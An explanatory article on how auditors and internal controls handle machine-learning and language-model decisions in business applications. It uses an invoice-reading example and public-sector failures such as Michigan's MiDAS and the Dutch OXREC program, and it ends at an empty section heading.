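# Checking, logging and inspecting AI decisions inside business applications

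## How does a business application control its decisions, and what does a model change?

A business application is software that carries out an organisation's routine transactions, such as paying suppliers, running the payroll or settling claims. These transactions move money and affect people's rights, so organisations use internal controls, which are checks meant to prevent or detect errors and fraud. Most of these checks date from paper offices, and accountants and auditors had worked out the theory behind them long before anyone used a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions, in these transactions. The old vocabulary still applies, but auditors can no longer infer everything they used to from it, as the example of an ordinary supplier invoice shows.

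### Controls, trails and assurance

*FISCAM* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) manual for auditors of computer systems, describes application controls as controls built directly into application software, over the input, processing and output of data. An input control might reject an invoice that has no date. A processing control might compare the price billed with the price agreed, and an output control might hold back a payment file whose total differs from the ledger. These controls are meant to ensure completeness (everything that belongs on the books is there), accuracy (the data are right and on time) and validity (the transaction really happened, concerns this organisation and followed its procedures). GAO uses the term user controls for checks that people perform, such as a clerk working through a list of rejected invoices.

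General controls, which businesses usually call IT general controls, cover all or most of an organisation's systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for IT auditors from the accounting firm BDO, lists four traditional domains: user access, program change, computer operations and program development. Application controls depend on general controls because they are part of programs that people can change. In the invoice example, a programmer who can alter the payment software without approval can switch off the price comparison. GAO therefore looks for evidence that staff authorise, document, test and independently review changes.

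Controls also differ in when they act. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to stop an error or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find one that has already occurred. Refusing to pay until the goods arrive is a preventive control. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes a detective one called "fast pay", under which US government agencies could pay bills of up to $25,000 before verifying delivery. The supplier needed a good record and had to agree to replace anything defective, since a detective control is of little use if nobody can correct the error.

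An audit trail is the chain of records that lets someone follow a transaction from its source document to the accounts and back. In the paper process that GAO describes, it was a file containing the order, the receiving report and the invoice, kept near the officer who had approved the payment in case of a management review or an outside audit. Software instead keeps an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, produced and did, which others can examine later.

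This record-keeping is meant to provide assurance, meaning evidence that lets someone other than the operator rely on the system. Federal certifying officers, who can be personally liable for the payments they authorise, traditionally had staff examine every invoice before payment. In the 1960s agencies began to examine random samples of the smaller invoices, and as payment volumes grew, oversight shifted from individual payments to the systems that process them. Officers no longer see the invoices, so they need what GAO calls "valid and documented assurances" that the systems and key controls work as intended and continue to do so. Such assurance is never absolute. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives the test in US securities law, which is that assurance is reasonable if it would satisfy careful officials managing their own affairs.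 This test is vague and leaves the acceptable number of errors to judgement.

### One invoice through a fixed-rule application

Suppose a company orders 40 air filters at $30 each, with a 2% discount if it pays within ten days. The supplier delivers the filters and sends a $1,200 invoice as an electronic file in which every field has a fixed place.

The application first checks that the invoice has the required fields: supplier number, invoice number, date, order number, quantity, unit price, total, and payment terms. It looks up the supplier in the approved list, multiplies the quantity of 40 by the unit price of $30, and searches its history for the same invoice number to avoid paying twice.

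The three-way match comes next. In the manual version, a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and a receiving document to make sure that the company is paying for what it ordered and received. O'Reilly's *3–9. Automate Three-Way Matching* calls this manual process painfully slow. The application makes the same comparison instantly. All three documents show 40 filters, and the order and the invoice agree on $30. If the warehouse had counted 38, the application would have put the invoice on hold for a clerk.

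Next the application codes the invoice, which means choosing the account to charge, using a table that assigns filters to maintenance supplies. It approves invoices up to a set limit, say $5,000, and sends larger ones to a manager. Then it posts the invoice, entering $1,200 as a maintenance cost and as a debt to the supplier, and schedules a payment of $1,176 within the ten days. Finally, it writes a log entry with the time, the invoice, the result of each check, the account and the approval.

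Each of these steps follows a written rule, so an auditor who doubts a result can apply the same rules to the same file by hand. If the answers differ, the application has a defect that will affect every invoice of the same kind until a programmer repairs it. Because the application is this consistent, auditing rules let an auditor test an automated control once instead of many times.

### The same invoice with a model in the middle

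Many suppliers send PDFs, scans and photographs in hundreds of layouts, and companies use models to read them. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) lists extracting data from invoices and purchase orders among the common uses of AI. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose framework for internal control is widely used, has extended that framework to generative AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) uses invoice extraction as a recurring example, in which a third-party language model extracts the fields from suppliers' PDFs.

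Several kinds of model do this work. A scoring model turns facts about a case into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A document reader finds fields in a PDF or an image and transcribes them. A language model, trained to predict the next words of a text, responds to written instructions with text and can also classify or summarise. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes several steps towards a goal by using other software, for instance by opening a supplier's record in the accounting system and changing it.

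Suppose the filter company installs a document reader that also assigns the account. The required fields, the match, the approval limit, the posting and the log stay the same. Only the reading and coding step changes, because it no longer follows written rules, such as that the total is at the bottom right or that filters are maintenance supplies. Instead, developers train a model on labelled examples, here invoices on which people have already marked the right supplier, total and account. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues, describes this as supervised learning.

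The auditor therefore has nothing to work from. Inspecting the model's internal numbers doesn't help much. Such models are usually neural networks, and Tortosa Illana and colleagues consider it difficult or even impossible to explain directly why a neural network produces a given result. The only remaining check is to compare the output with the invoice, which requires a person to read the invoice, the work the company bought the model to avoid.

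A model also changes the character of errors. If the company processes 100,000 supplier invoices a month and the model gets at least one field wrong on 2% of them (a round figure for illustration, not a measurement), 2,000 invoices a month will be faulty, or about 95 every working day. This can happen even when the model is highly accurate on each field. If an invoice has ten fields and the model gets each one right 99.8% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%. If errors also fall independently across invoices, the monthly total has a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, so nearly every month would bring between 1,900 and 2,100 faulty invoices. The company could therefore estimate the number of errors closely without knowing which invoices contained them.

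The model gives each invoice a confidence score, which the company uses to identify doubtful ones. The application automatically pays invoices that score above a set level, called the confidence threshold, once they pass the other checks, and sends those below it to a clerk. COSO describes the same arrangement for software that posts accounting entries. How many of the 2,000 invoices fall above or below the threshold depends on how well the score predicts whether the model is right.

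The old checks will stop some of the other errors. If the model returns a total of $12,000 for the filters, the match fails, because the order says $1,200. But the match now compares the order with the model's version of the invoice, and some invoice fields have no counterpart in the order. In one of COSO's examples, a tool that extracted discount terms from suppliers' contracts returned "no discount" when a new template used unfamiliar phrasing. The same misreading on the filter invoice would cost the company $24, even though the quantity, price and total all matched. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* class any payment in an incorrect amount as improper, whether or not the error was intentional. If the account code is wrong, the supplier gets the right sum but the company's books are wrong.

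Clerks who type in invoices also make mistakes at some rate, and nobody can read their internal workings, so offices have relied on sampling and second looks. Those remedies are worth reconsidering for a model. KPMG makes a similar comparison, likening human review of an AI output to a manager's review of a subordinate's work. But using a model differs in two ways. First, one model reads all 100,000 invoices, so its mistakes are less independent than those of twenty clerks. COSO describes a contract-reading tool whose accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes. An average error rate of 2% could likewise conceal a supplier whose layout the model misreads every month, and such clusters would also make the monthly total vary more than the calculation above suggests. Second, fixed-rule automation had removed scattered, one-off errors from this step, and the model brings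 them back where people have stopped looking for them.

The usual idea of a failed control also fits models badly. PCAOB recognises deficiencies in design, where a control would miss its objective even if it operated as designed, and deficiencies in operation, where a well-designed control does not operate as designed. If a control relies on a model that works as built but gets 2,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, it is hard to place under either heading. COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to evolve from a single pass-or-fail measure towards tolerances on several measures. The organisation would then have to state a tolerable error rate, the highest share of wrong decisions it will accept, which it seldom had to do for fixed-rule applications.

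Finally, a model may give different outputs for the same invoice. Language models commonly choose each next word by a weighted random draw, so a second run can produce a different account code. The vendor may also have replaced the model with a new version between runs. KPMG contrasts deterministic AI systems, which give consistent outputs, with probabilistic ones, which give uncertain outputs. "Uncertain" can mean that an output may be wrong or that it may not repeat, and these are better treated separately. A scoring model that nobody retrains will normally give the same applicant the same score every time, even if that score is wrong.

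### Model-level error

A model-level error is a wrong output from a model that ran as built, on input that the application accepted as valid. An output is wrong if it doesn't match the facts, such as the terms printed on the invoice or the account that company policy prescribes. The definition is narrow because other kinds of failure can cause the same loss.

The $24 discount may have been missed for several reasons. It was a software bug if the model returned the correct terms and a faulty line of code dropped them before payment. The program then departed from its specification, and a programmer can find the line. It was bad data if the scan cut off the bottom of the page or the supplier printed last year's terms, since a perfect reader would have failed too. It was misuse if staff had started to feed the model handwritten bills, on which nobody had tested it, or if someone had lowered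 the confidence threshold to clear a backlog. Outsiders can also misuse the model, for example when a supplier hides text in a document to steer its output. If the page was complete and legible, the software intact and the use authorised, and the model still returned "no discount", the error is at the level of the model.

Whether a problem counts as a model-level error or bad data depends partly on the company's own rules. Misreading a smudged fax is a model-level error as long as the application accepts faxes as valid input, but the same page becomes bad data if the company decides to refuse faxes. Model-level errors can also occur with legible input. COSO describes an accounting team whose model used past invoices to record expected costs before the bills arrived. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the monthly cost that was still due. Nothing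 in the example suggests a forged invoice or a broken program. The team caught the omission when it compared figures at month-end, a detective control, but had to extend the closing of the books and make an adjustment the following month.

Each kind of fault has to be looked for in a different place. Testing and change approval are meant to find bugs, input checks to stop bad data, and access rights and approved settings to limit misuse. A model-level error can occur even when the program is the approved version, the access list is in order and the input has passed every check, so reviewing those controls would not reveal it. BDO therefore tells auditors to assess the reliability of a model's outputs separately from the general controls over access, change, operations and development, so that an audit covers both.

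## Why can a system pass its control tests while the model is wrong?

Suppose the filter company's document reader gets a field wrong on 2,000 invoices every month. At year-end, an auditor tests who can change the payment software, sends an invoice through the three-way match, inspects the log and finds that everything works. These findings are correct, even though the reader made errors on 24,000 invoices that year. Auditors designed such tests for programs that treat all cases of the same kind alike, and they rarely had to ask what the results would mean for a program that doesn't.

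### Why auditors test a program only once

The reasoning is clearest in an appendix to AS 2201, which PCAOB adopted in 2007. It starts from the observation that entirely automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". Unlike a program, a clerk who compares invoices with orders can get tired or go on holiday, so a good result in March is weak evidence that the clerk will be careful in December.

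The PCAOB therefore allows a strategy called benchmarking. In the first year, the auditor tests the automated control to set a baseline. In a later year, the auditor tests the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline. If both checks pass, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the first test, that the automated control still works. Evidence that it has not changed might be a report showing when programmers last compiled each program, that is, turned its source code into running software. If they last compiled the matching program before the baseline, nobody has altered it since.

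For a fixed rule, this is close to proof. Last year the match held an invoice for 40 filters because the warehouse had counted 38. The code hasn't changed, so it will hold such an invoice again.

The same reasoning supports a common practice within a single year, the "test of one", in which the auditor tries an automated control on one transaction. Under FISCAM, GAO's audit manual, an auditor testing application controls "may observe one or a few instances" and base the conclusion partly on the general controls. For other controls, GAO expects more testing the more often the control operates, with five to nine items for a weekly control and a statistical sample for a daily one. A program that runs 100,000 times a month can therefore need less testing than a clerk's weekly review. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* also instructs auditors who rely on manual controls to test how consistently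 people apply them.

Some accountants consider a single transaction too few even for ordinary software. An article in Insight Magazine, from the Illinois CPA Society, points out that a transaction can follow one of many scenarios, and that an auditor learns more by testing those the system should block than by testing only a successful one. For the match, the auditor would try an invoice with the wrong quantity and another with the wrong price. Testing one item per path is a sensible refinement, and it works because programmers wrote the paths and an auditor can list them from the code.

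### What one test item proves about a model

A fixed rule handles all invoices of a given kind either correctly or incorrectly, so an auditor needs to test only one. The document reader is wrong on 2% of invoices, so testing one is nearly worthless. An invoice picked at random will pass 98% of the time, and an auditor who treats the reader like a fixed rule would wrongly conclude that it gets all such invoices right. If the invoice fails, the auditor would conclude that the reader gets them all wrong, which is also false.

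The auditor might instead test the invoice-reading model as they would a busy clerk, by examining 25 invoices. Assuming random selection and independent errors, a model that reads 98% of invoices correctly has a 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, chance of getting all 25 right. The same calculation for a better and a worse model follows.

| Share of invoices with an error | Faulty invoices a month | Chance that one test item passes | Chance that 25 items all pass |
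|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 99.5% | 88% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 98% | 60% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 90% | 7% |

A sample of 25 invoices would usually expose a model that is wrong on a tenth of them. It barely distinguishes a model that gets 500 invoices wrong a month from one that gets 2,000 wrong, because a sample with no errors is only about one and a half times as likely from the better model. A larger sample can tell the two apart, and how large it must be depends on how precise the answer has to be.

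Suppose instead that the errors are clustered, and all 2,000 faulty invoices come from a single supplier whose discount line the reader always misses. Every invoice from that supplier, and no other, would then fail the test, much as with an ordinary bug. Testing one item per path would find the fault if the auditor knew that this supplier's layout was a path. But no programmer wrote that path, so no document lists it. The reader's accuracy may depend on the template, the scan quality or the phrasing of the terms, and the auditor has to guess which of these matter. COSO suggests tracking accuracy separately for each template type, which is a reasonable guess at where accuracy differs.

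The auditor may also never test the model. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, distinguishes AI that a company embeds in a process from AI that it relies on as a control. At the filter company, the invoice reader is part of the process and the match is the control. An auditor who tests the match can correctly conclude that it stops invoices that differ from the order, but the test doesn't show whether the reader supplied the right figures. The match also doesn't compare discount terms.

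Even an auditor who knew the error rate might have good reason not to pursue it. The PCAOB's standard AS 2201 does not require tests of controls whose failure could not plausibly cause a material misstatement, meaning an error in the accounts large enough to matter to their readers. If each of the 2,000 faulty invoices cost the company a $24 discount, the loss would be $48,000 a month. With invoices averaging $1,200, that is 0.04% of the $120 million in monthly purchases. An auditor could honestly report that the accounts were fairly stated. That finding offers little reassurance when a model decides something other than payments. A wrongly refused benefit claim may be trivial in the agency's accounts but very serious for the claimant.

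### What counts as "unchanged"

Benchmarking also requires evidence that the control has not changed. This is harder to get than it looks when the control uses a model, especially one that a vendor runs on its own computers.

PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can, and the customer's own change records won't show the vendor's changes. In one of COSO's cases, a vendor updated the optical character recognition software, which turns images into text, used by a legal team's contract-reading tool, and the tool's performance fell. The team noticed in its quarterly monitoring and returned to the earlier version within 24 hours, but with quarterly checks such a fault could go unnoticed for nearly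 three months.

Staff can change a model's behaviour without the vendor's help. A language model works from a prompt, the company's written instructions, and rewording one sentence about where to look for payment terms could alter the output on thousands of invoices. If the company treats prompts as ordinary text, the people who approve program changes never see the edit.

Many language models also retrieve documents, such as the company's accounting policy or a supplier's contract, before they answer. COSO describes a finance team whose cash-flow scenarios relied on outdated payment terms from an old customer contract. In another example, a vendor changed the interface to a data feed, the feed stopped updating, and a marketing team's model kept producing summaries that omitted a major competitor's new product. Both faults were in the source material, so checking whether anyone had changed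 the model would not have revealed them.

A control can also stop working because the business changes. PCAOB gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts, which fails once the company begins to post credits. Auditors should consider such changes when they decide how soon to retest the control. A programmer can state the assumption behind a written rule so that an auditor can check whether it still holds, but a trained model's assumptions are implicit in its training examples, and people tend to discover them when new data violates them. In an example from COSO, a system for finding duplicate supplier records missed matches when new suppliers arrived with amounts in a local currency format.

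In AS 2201, the PCAOB notes that an automated control may depend on "related files, tables, data, and parameters". Its example is an interest calculation that depends on the accuracy of a table of rates. This caveat arguably already covers models, because a neural network is mostly a very large table of numbers. An auditor who takes the caveat seriously will therefore examine those numbers.

An auditor can check a model for tampering, much as they would a rate table, but can't check it for errors the same way. With a rate table, the auditor can compare each line with the rates that the bank approved. A model has no approved list of what each number ought to be. The auditor can compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, to show that the model's stored numbers are the same as last year's, but any errors in those numbers will still be there.

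If the company kept the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the mix of incoming invoices unchanged, PCAOB's logic would apply to the model too. The auditor could then carry forward last year's error rate, whereas for a fixed rule the auditor can carry forward last year's pass. A company that had measured a 2% error rate could expect about 2% again, but an auditor who had tested only one invoice would have almost nothing to carry forward. Benchmarking could therefore work for models if the baseline were an error rate measured on a defined population of invoices, and if the auditor measured it again whenever the model or the population changed.

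### Security catalogues and service-organisation reports

The company may offer other assurances, such as compliance with a security standard. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. GAO mapped all the NIST controls to an earlier edition of its audit manual, so auditors of federal systems have long worked with both.

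The NIST control on input validation covers whether data have an acceptable format, length and range of values. NIST's requirements for audit records cover what happened, when and where, who or what caused it, and the outcome. ISO/IEC 27001 similarly includes a control for keeping and protecting logs of activities, exceptions and faults. In the case of the missed discount, the PDF is a valid file of a permitted size from an approved supplier, and the log accurately records that the reader returned "no discount" at 10:42. The company has met each requirement even though the answer is wrong. It would be unfair to call this a defect in either catalogue, since these controls exist to guard against attack, tampering and loss. A security certificate is therefore not evidence that the model is accurate.

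Service-organisation reports raise the same difficulty. When an outside firm runs part of a company's processing, that firm can hire its own auditor to report on its controls, and the customer's auditor may use the report as evidence. Under the PCAOB's conditions, a description of the controls is not evidence that they worked, so the report must also include tests, their results and an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a stated period. The customer's auditor then considers the period, the applications covered and the test results.

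Suppose the vendor of the document reader provides such a report for January to September. The vendor's auditor found that managers approved every release of the model and that only authorised engineers could reach the servers. The report does not measure how well the reader handles the filter company's invoices, and it does not cover a version released in October. The PCAOB requires further work when a significant time separates the report from the year-end. The first step is to ask the company's managers what has changed at the vendor, but managers who use a hosted model may not know.

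One procedure on PCAOB's list would expose the error. The auditor can test the customer's own re-performance of selected items. Here, someone at the filter company would read the selected invoices and compare them with what the vendor's model returned. But an auditor who judges the vendor's report sufficient does not have to use this procedure.

### New guidance from COSO and FEI

Accounting bodies have responded to these problems. COSO's guidance, published in February 2026, starts from the principle that controls should treat a generative model's outputs "as claims requiring validation", not as facts by default. This reverses the presumption behind the test of one, that a program that has passed is right until somebody changes it. If a model outputs "no discount", the company should be able to support that claim from the invoice itself.

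COSO's guidance extends change control beyond program code to prompts, confidence thresholds and the sources from which a model retrieves documents. For all of these, it recommends that companies keep version histories, approvals and a way to restore the earlier version. It also recommends reassessing risk before a change takes effect, including a change by a vendor, whose contract may need to require notice. In its example of an agent that posts accounting entries, several people must approve any change to the confidence threshold, and staff check a sample of postings afterwards. Such measures would largely settle what counts as an unchanged system, but they do nothing about an error the model has made since it was installed.

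For such errors the company needs evidence about the outputs themselves, and COSO lists five ways to get it. They match a list that Amie Thuener, Alphabet's corporate controller, presented at a conference in December 2025, according to KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025):

- People review the outputs, either redoing all the work or checking a sample chosen by risk.
- The company runs the model on test cases whose right answers it already knows.
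- It compares the model with an independent second model or a fixed algorithm.
- It analyses the stream of outputs for anomalies and drift, meaning a change over time in the model's inputs or in how they relate to the right answer.
- An outside party reviews or certifies the model.

Testing the model on cases with known answers addresses the weakness of the test of one most directly, because it gives an error rate. If the model gets 20 of 1,000 test invoices wrong, the company can estimate an error rate of 2%. That estimate holds only for invoices like those in the test, so results from clean PDFs would be a poor guide to errors on scanned faxes. A second model helps where the two disagree, but both may misread the same unusual phrase. COSO says the combination of checks depends on the risk and the purpose of the control. It expects stronger evidence where management relies on the model's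 output than where a person redoes the work.

Monitoring outputs is attractive because it costs little and runs all the time. KPMG reports that Anita Doutt, an accountant on the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said at the same conference that AI models require continuous monitoring and not just periodic checks. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) also says that "set-and-forget" does not work. It suggests watching transaction volumes, transaction sizes and the share of outputs that people override, and adds that companies should also evaluate accuracy. Evaluating accuracy is essential because a model that has missed the same discounts since installation produces steady volumes, normal sizes and few overrides, so a dashboard of those measures would show no problem.

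COSO suggests using tolerances instead of a single pass or fail, which goes further towards solving the problem than anything else in the guidance. If the filter company had decided in advance to accept errors on no more than 1% of invoices, it could report a failure when the reader made errors on 2%, even if every program was unchanged and every log complete. However, COSO gives no figures for accuracy, and a company that chose 3% would report the same reader as satisfactory. No single figure could be right for both filter invoices and benefit claims, but without one, the most important decision is left to the organisation, which has an interest in setting a lenient limit.

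FEI's framework, published in 2026, recommends the same approaches as COSO except for outside validation. Controllers and chief accounting officers from large public companies wrote it for use under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that makes managers of listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting. It advises companies to validate outcomes rather than try to audit the "black box" inside. It also explains which AI systems the law covers and how to resolve outliers. FEI expects to revise the framework as the technology and the rules develop.

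### Do the existing principles suffice?

The new guidance mostly treats the old principles as enough. COSO kept the five components and 17 principles of its 2013 framework. KPMG reports that the panellists at the 2025 conference wanted a framework specific to AI but saw it as an evolution of existing principles. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* calls the COSO framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements "sound".

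The PCAOB and GAO texts support the view that the principles are fine and the trouble comes from auditors who see the word "automated" and follow habit. PCAOB permits benchmarking but doesn't require it, and asks auditors to consider whether the application is stable and whether they can match the control to a defined program. A hosted language model does poorly on both counts, so a careful auditor would already decline to benchmark it. GAO allows auditors to verify the accuracy of an application's results as well as watch it run. Whatever auditors conclude about controls, PCAOB also requires them to perform substantive procedures, which test the amounts in the accounts directly, and to consider what any errors they find imply about the controls.

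But the same FEI article acknowledges that these frameworks were not designed for AI systems that make or influence financial reporting decisions. The gap shows in what auditors count. GAO's manual already covers most of the statistics needed to test a model, including random samples, a stated confidence level and a tolerable rate of deviation, but it defines a deviation "in terms of controls not followed". A model that wrongly returns "no discount" from a legible page has not violated any control. An auditor could draw 1,000 invoices, confirm that each went through the match and has the required approval and log entry, and report no deviations, even though about 20 of them contain a wrong field. To count the wrong fields, the auditor needs an answer key, which someone has to make by reading the invoices.

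The other safeguards have a similar limitation. Questions about stability and elapsed time prompt an auditor to look again when something has changed, but a constant error rate does not. Substantive procedures target errors that are material to the accounts, and 0.04% of purchases is unlikely to be material. Existing principles therefore allow an auditor to find the problem but do not require anyone to look for it, which is not enough for an organisation that wants to know whether its model is right.

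In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the auditing standards used in many countries outside the United States, proposed revisions to three of them (IAASB, 2026). AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, summarises the drafts. The drafts include guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls, and the board is asking for views on that guidance.

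The same drafts would drop the rule that auditors always perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions. AUASB explains that tests of controls alone could suffice in narrow circumstances, where the risk is neither significant nor towards the higher end and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. Routine supplier invoices seem likely to qualify. If an auditor then tested a model-based step as though it were a fixed rule, the auditor might never check the amounts directly. The board would also require auditors to stand back and evaluate whether the evidence is sufficient, which could lead a sceptical auditor to catch this gap. Comments close on December 15, 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. They would apply at least 18 months later under the proposal, so they would not take effect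 until 2029.

There is little evidence that the new guidance works. COSO describes its five approaches as emerging industry practice and illustrates them with unnamed companies, but gives no error rates from before and after. When the supplier switched to quarterly billing, an ordinary month-end comparison caught the mistake, and the company added its AI-specific alerts only afterwards. The contract reader is stronger evidence because routine monitoring of the model did detect the vendor's faulty update, but COSO does not give the size of the drop or the number of contracts affected. FEI's announcement reports no results from companies that have used its framework.

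Parts of the guidance need no field trial. Statisticians established long ago that checking a random sample of outputs against the right answers, if done properly, will estimate the error rate. We don't yet know whether companies will build test sets that resemble their real invoices, set tolerances before seeing the results, and withdraw a model that exceeds them.

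## What has gone wrong in automated decision systems that had controls?

A company that overpays a supplier by $24 rarely has to explain the error publicly, so outsiders know little about how often invoice models make mistakes. Public bodies leave better records because people who are accused, scored or refused by them can appeal, sue or complain to an inspector. The best-documented failures therefore come mostly from government, and they tend to be large enough to have prompted an inquiry. These cases are useful for understanding how wrong decisions get past the checks around them, though they are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

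Some of these systems used no machine learning. They are still relevant because a program that correctly applies a wrong rule looks much like a model that runs as built but gives wrong results, at least to an auditor.

### Wrong rules and wrong data

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims and assess penalties. MiDAS was itself a control, and it ran on fixed rules with no machine learning. From October 2013 until August 2015, it could find a person guilty of fraud without any employee involved. A later review found that 93% of the determinations made by the computer were wrong (Associated Press, 2017).

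One cause was the averaging of quarterly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers a second group of cases, reports that the agency had used averaging in 72% of the findings it reversed. Averaging can produce a false accusation. For example, a worker might earn $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other seven. The employer correctly reports $6,000 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is about $462 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden earnings in the seven weeks when they had none.

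The usual controls would not catch this error because it is in the rule, which treats an average as a record of each week. The wage figure is genuine and within a normal range, the division is correct, and an auditor who repeated the calculation would get the same result.

The 93% is the share of accusations that were false, and the error rate across all claims can be much lower. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a rule flags all 1,000 of them along with 12,870 (13%) of the honest ones. The rule treats 87% of claims correctly, but 93% of its accusations are false. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy might have thought such a rule tolerable.

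Staff involvement did not solve the problem. The second group was roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had identified and employees had also worked on. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. That is much lower than the 93% reversed among fully automated cases, but employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped. The two groups totaled nearly 50,000 cases, including the more than 20,000 fully automated ones that the agency reviewed in 2016.

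According to Associated Press, an audit of the agency released in January 2017 was at least the fifth since 2011 to criticise it. The complaints in that audit included weak pursuit of delinquent employers and liens filed in counties where the employers owned no property. According to Michigan Public (2016), US Representative Sander Levin also wanted the state to re-examine every fraud finding, and called the use of a fully automated system for so long "completely reckless".

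An error this frequent would have been far easier to find than the filter company's 2%. If 93% of accusations are false, a random sample of two has a 99.5% chance of including at least one false accusation. But somebody in Michigan would have had to check the accusations against weekly payslips, because checking them against the rule would only have confirmed them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made nearly the same mistake, also without machine learning. It divided welfare recipients' annual income evenly across fortnights and treated differences from the fortnightly amounts they had reported as evidence of debt.

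The British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for families because its data wrongly showed that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) puts the number of families at 23,000, citing the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending. Nothing in the article suggests that HMRC used a learned model. Short of experienced staff, HMRC had removed a check against PAYE records, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages. The check was a simple and largely independent test of the emigration data, since someone whose British employer still deducts tax every month has probably not left the country.

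### A published formula in a faulty program

The Dutch probation service started with a better basis for its decisions, a risk model called OXREC that researchers at Oxford University had developed, published and validated. They fitted its formula to the records of Swedish prisoners. The model uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years, and then assigns a low, medium or high risk category. Probation officers consider the result when they advise prosecutors and courts. OXREC is far simpler than a neural network, but it is still a learned model because its weights come from data.

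The service's program never calculated the formula correctly. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch justice inspectorate published in February 2026, identifies three programming faults:

- The program swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which raised the estimates for non-prisoners and lowered those for prisoners.
- It classed people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, this mistake happened to cancel out.
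- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the estimate of general reoffending, where the published study has 0.571.

The inspectors used the version-control system, the code and the design documents to establish that all three faults dated from the launch in 2018. This is awkward for benchmarking, because the proof that these parts of the program had not changed also showed that they had been wrong for seven years.

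To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of inputs through both the intended formula and the version the service had used. For general reoffending, about 21% of combinations landed in the wrong risk category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6%. These results also reflect the service's choices about the model, such as leaving out two of its original variables.

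The simulation counts rare combinations of characteristics as heavily as common ones, so the share of real people who got the wrong category may differ from 21%. The service used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If the simulated rate held in practice, around 9,000 of those uses a year would have produced a wrong category, but the true number could be well above or below this. The inspectorate didn't examine how the errors affected probation advice or sentences, but it found 97 published court judgments that mentioned OXREC estimates.

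Two safeguards had been in place. The first was the validation, which the service commissioned before launch to test the formula on Dutch offenders. It found that the estimates were too high, and the developers lowered them for everyone. The formula also separated reoffenders from others less well than in the Swedish study, scoring 0.68 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. But the validation tested only the formula, so it could not reveal mistakes in the program that later ran it.

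The other safeguard was the probation officer, who could depart from the OXREC result if they gave reasons. Officers' judgements matched the result in 78% of cases. Officers had little chance of spotting the faults, since an estimate of 34% looks as plausible as the correct 39%, and the software didn't show which characteristics had contributed most. A training podcast had also told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin.

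The inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms revealed the faults in 2025. The inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to detect them and no periodic revalidation. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the service paused OXREC from February 12, 2026.

A tester could have found the swap by working out one prisoner's score by hand. OXREC gives the same answer every time, so one test for each type of person would have been enough. But the tester would have needed to take the expected answer from the published study. A tester who used the service's own design documents instead might have repeated the mistake and recorded a pass.

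Fixing the program would still leave errors in the model. Officers can't record a severe mental illness in OXREC, so it calculates everyone's risk as if they had none and underestimates it for those who do. The service also defines 11 of the 13 inputs differently from how the original researchers did. In the Swedish data, "employed" meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The answers are valid on the form, but the formula gives them weights meant for the original definitions.

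The credit bureau Equifax had a related problem in 2022, when a software change altered the inputs to consumers' credit scores. The fault was again in ordinary code, not in the scoring model. Unlike the probation service, Equifax had a correct earlier version, so running the same consumers' data through the old and new software could have exposed the difference.

### Models that answered the wrong question

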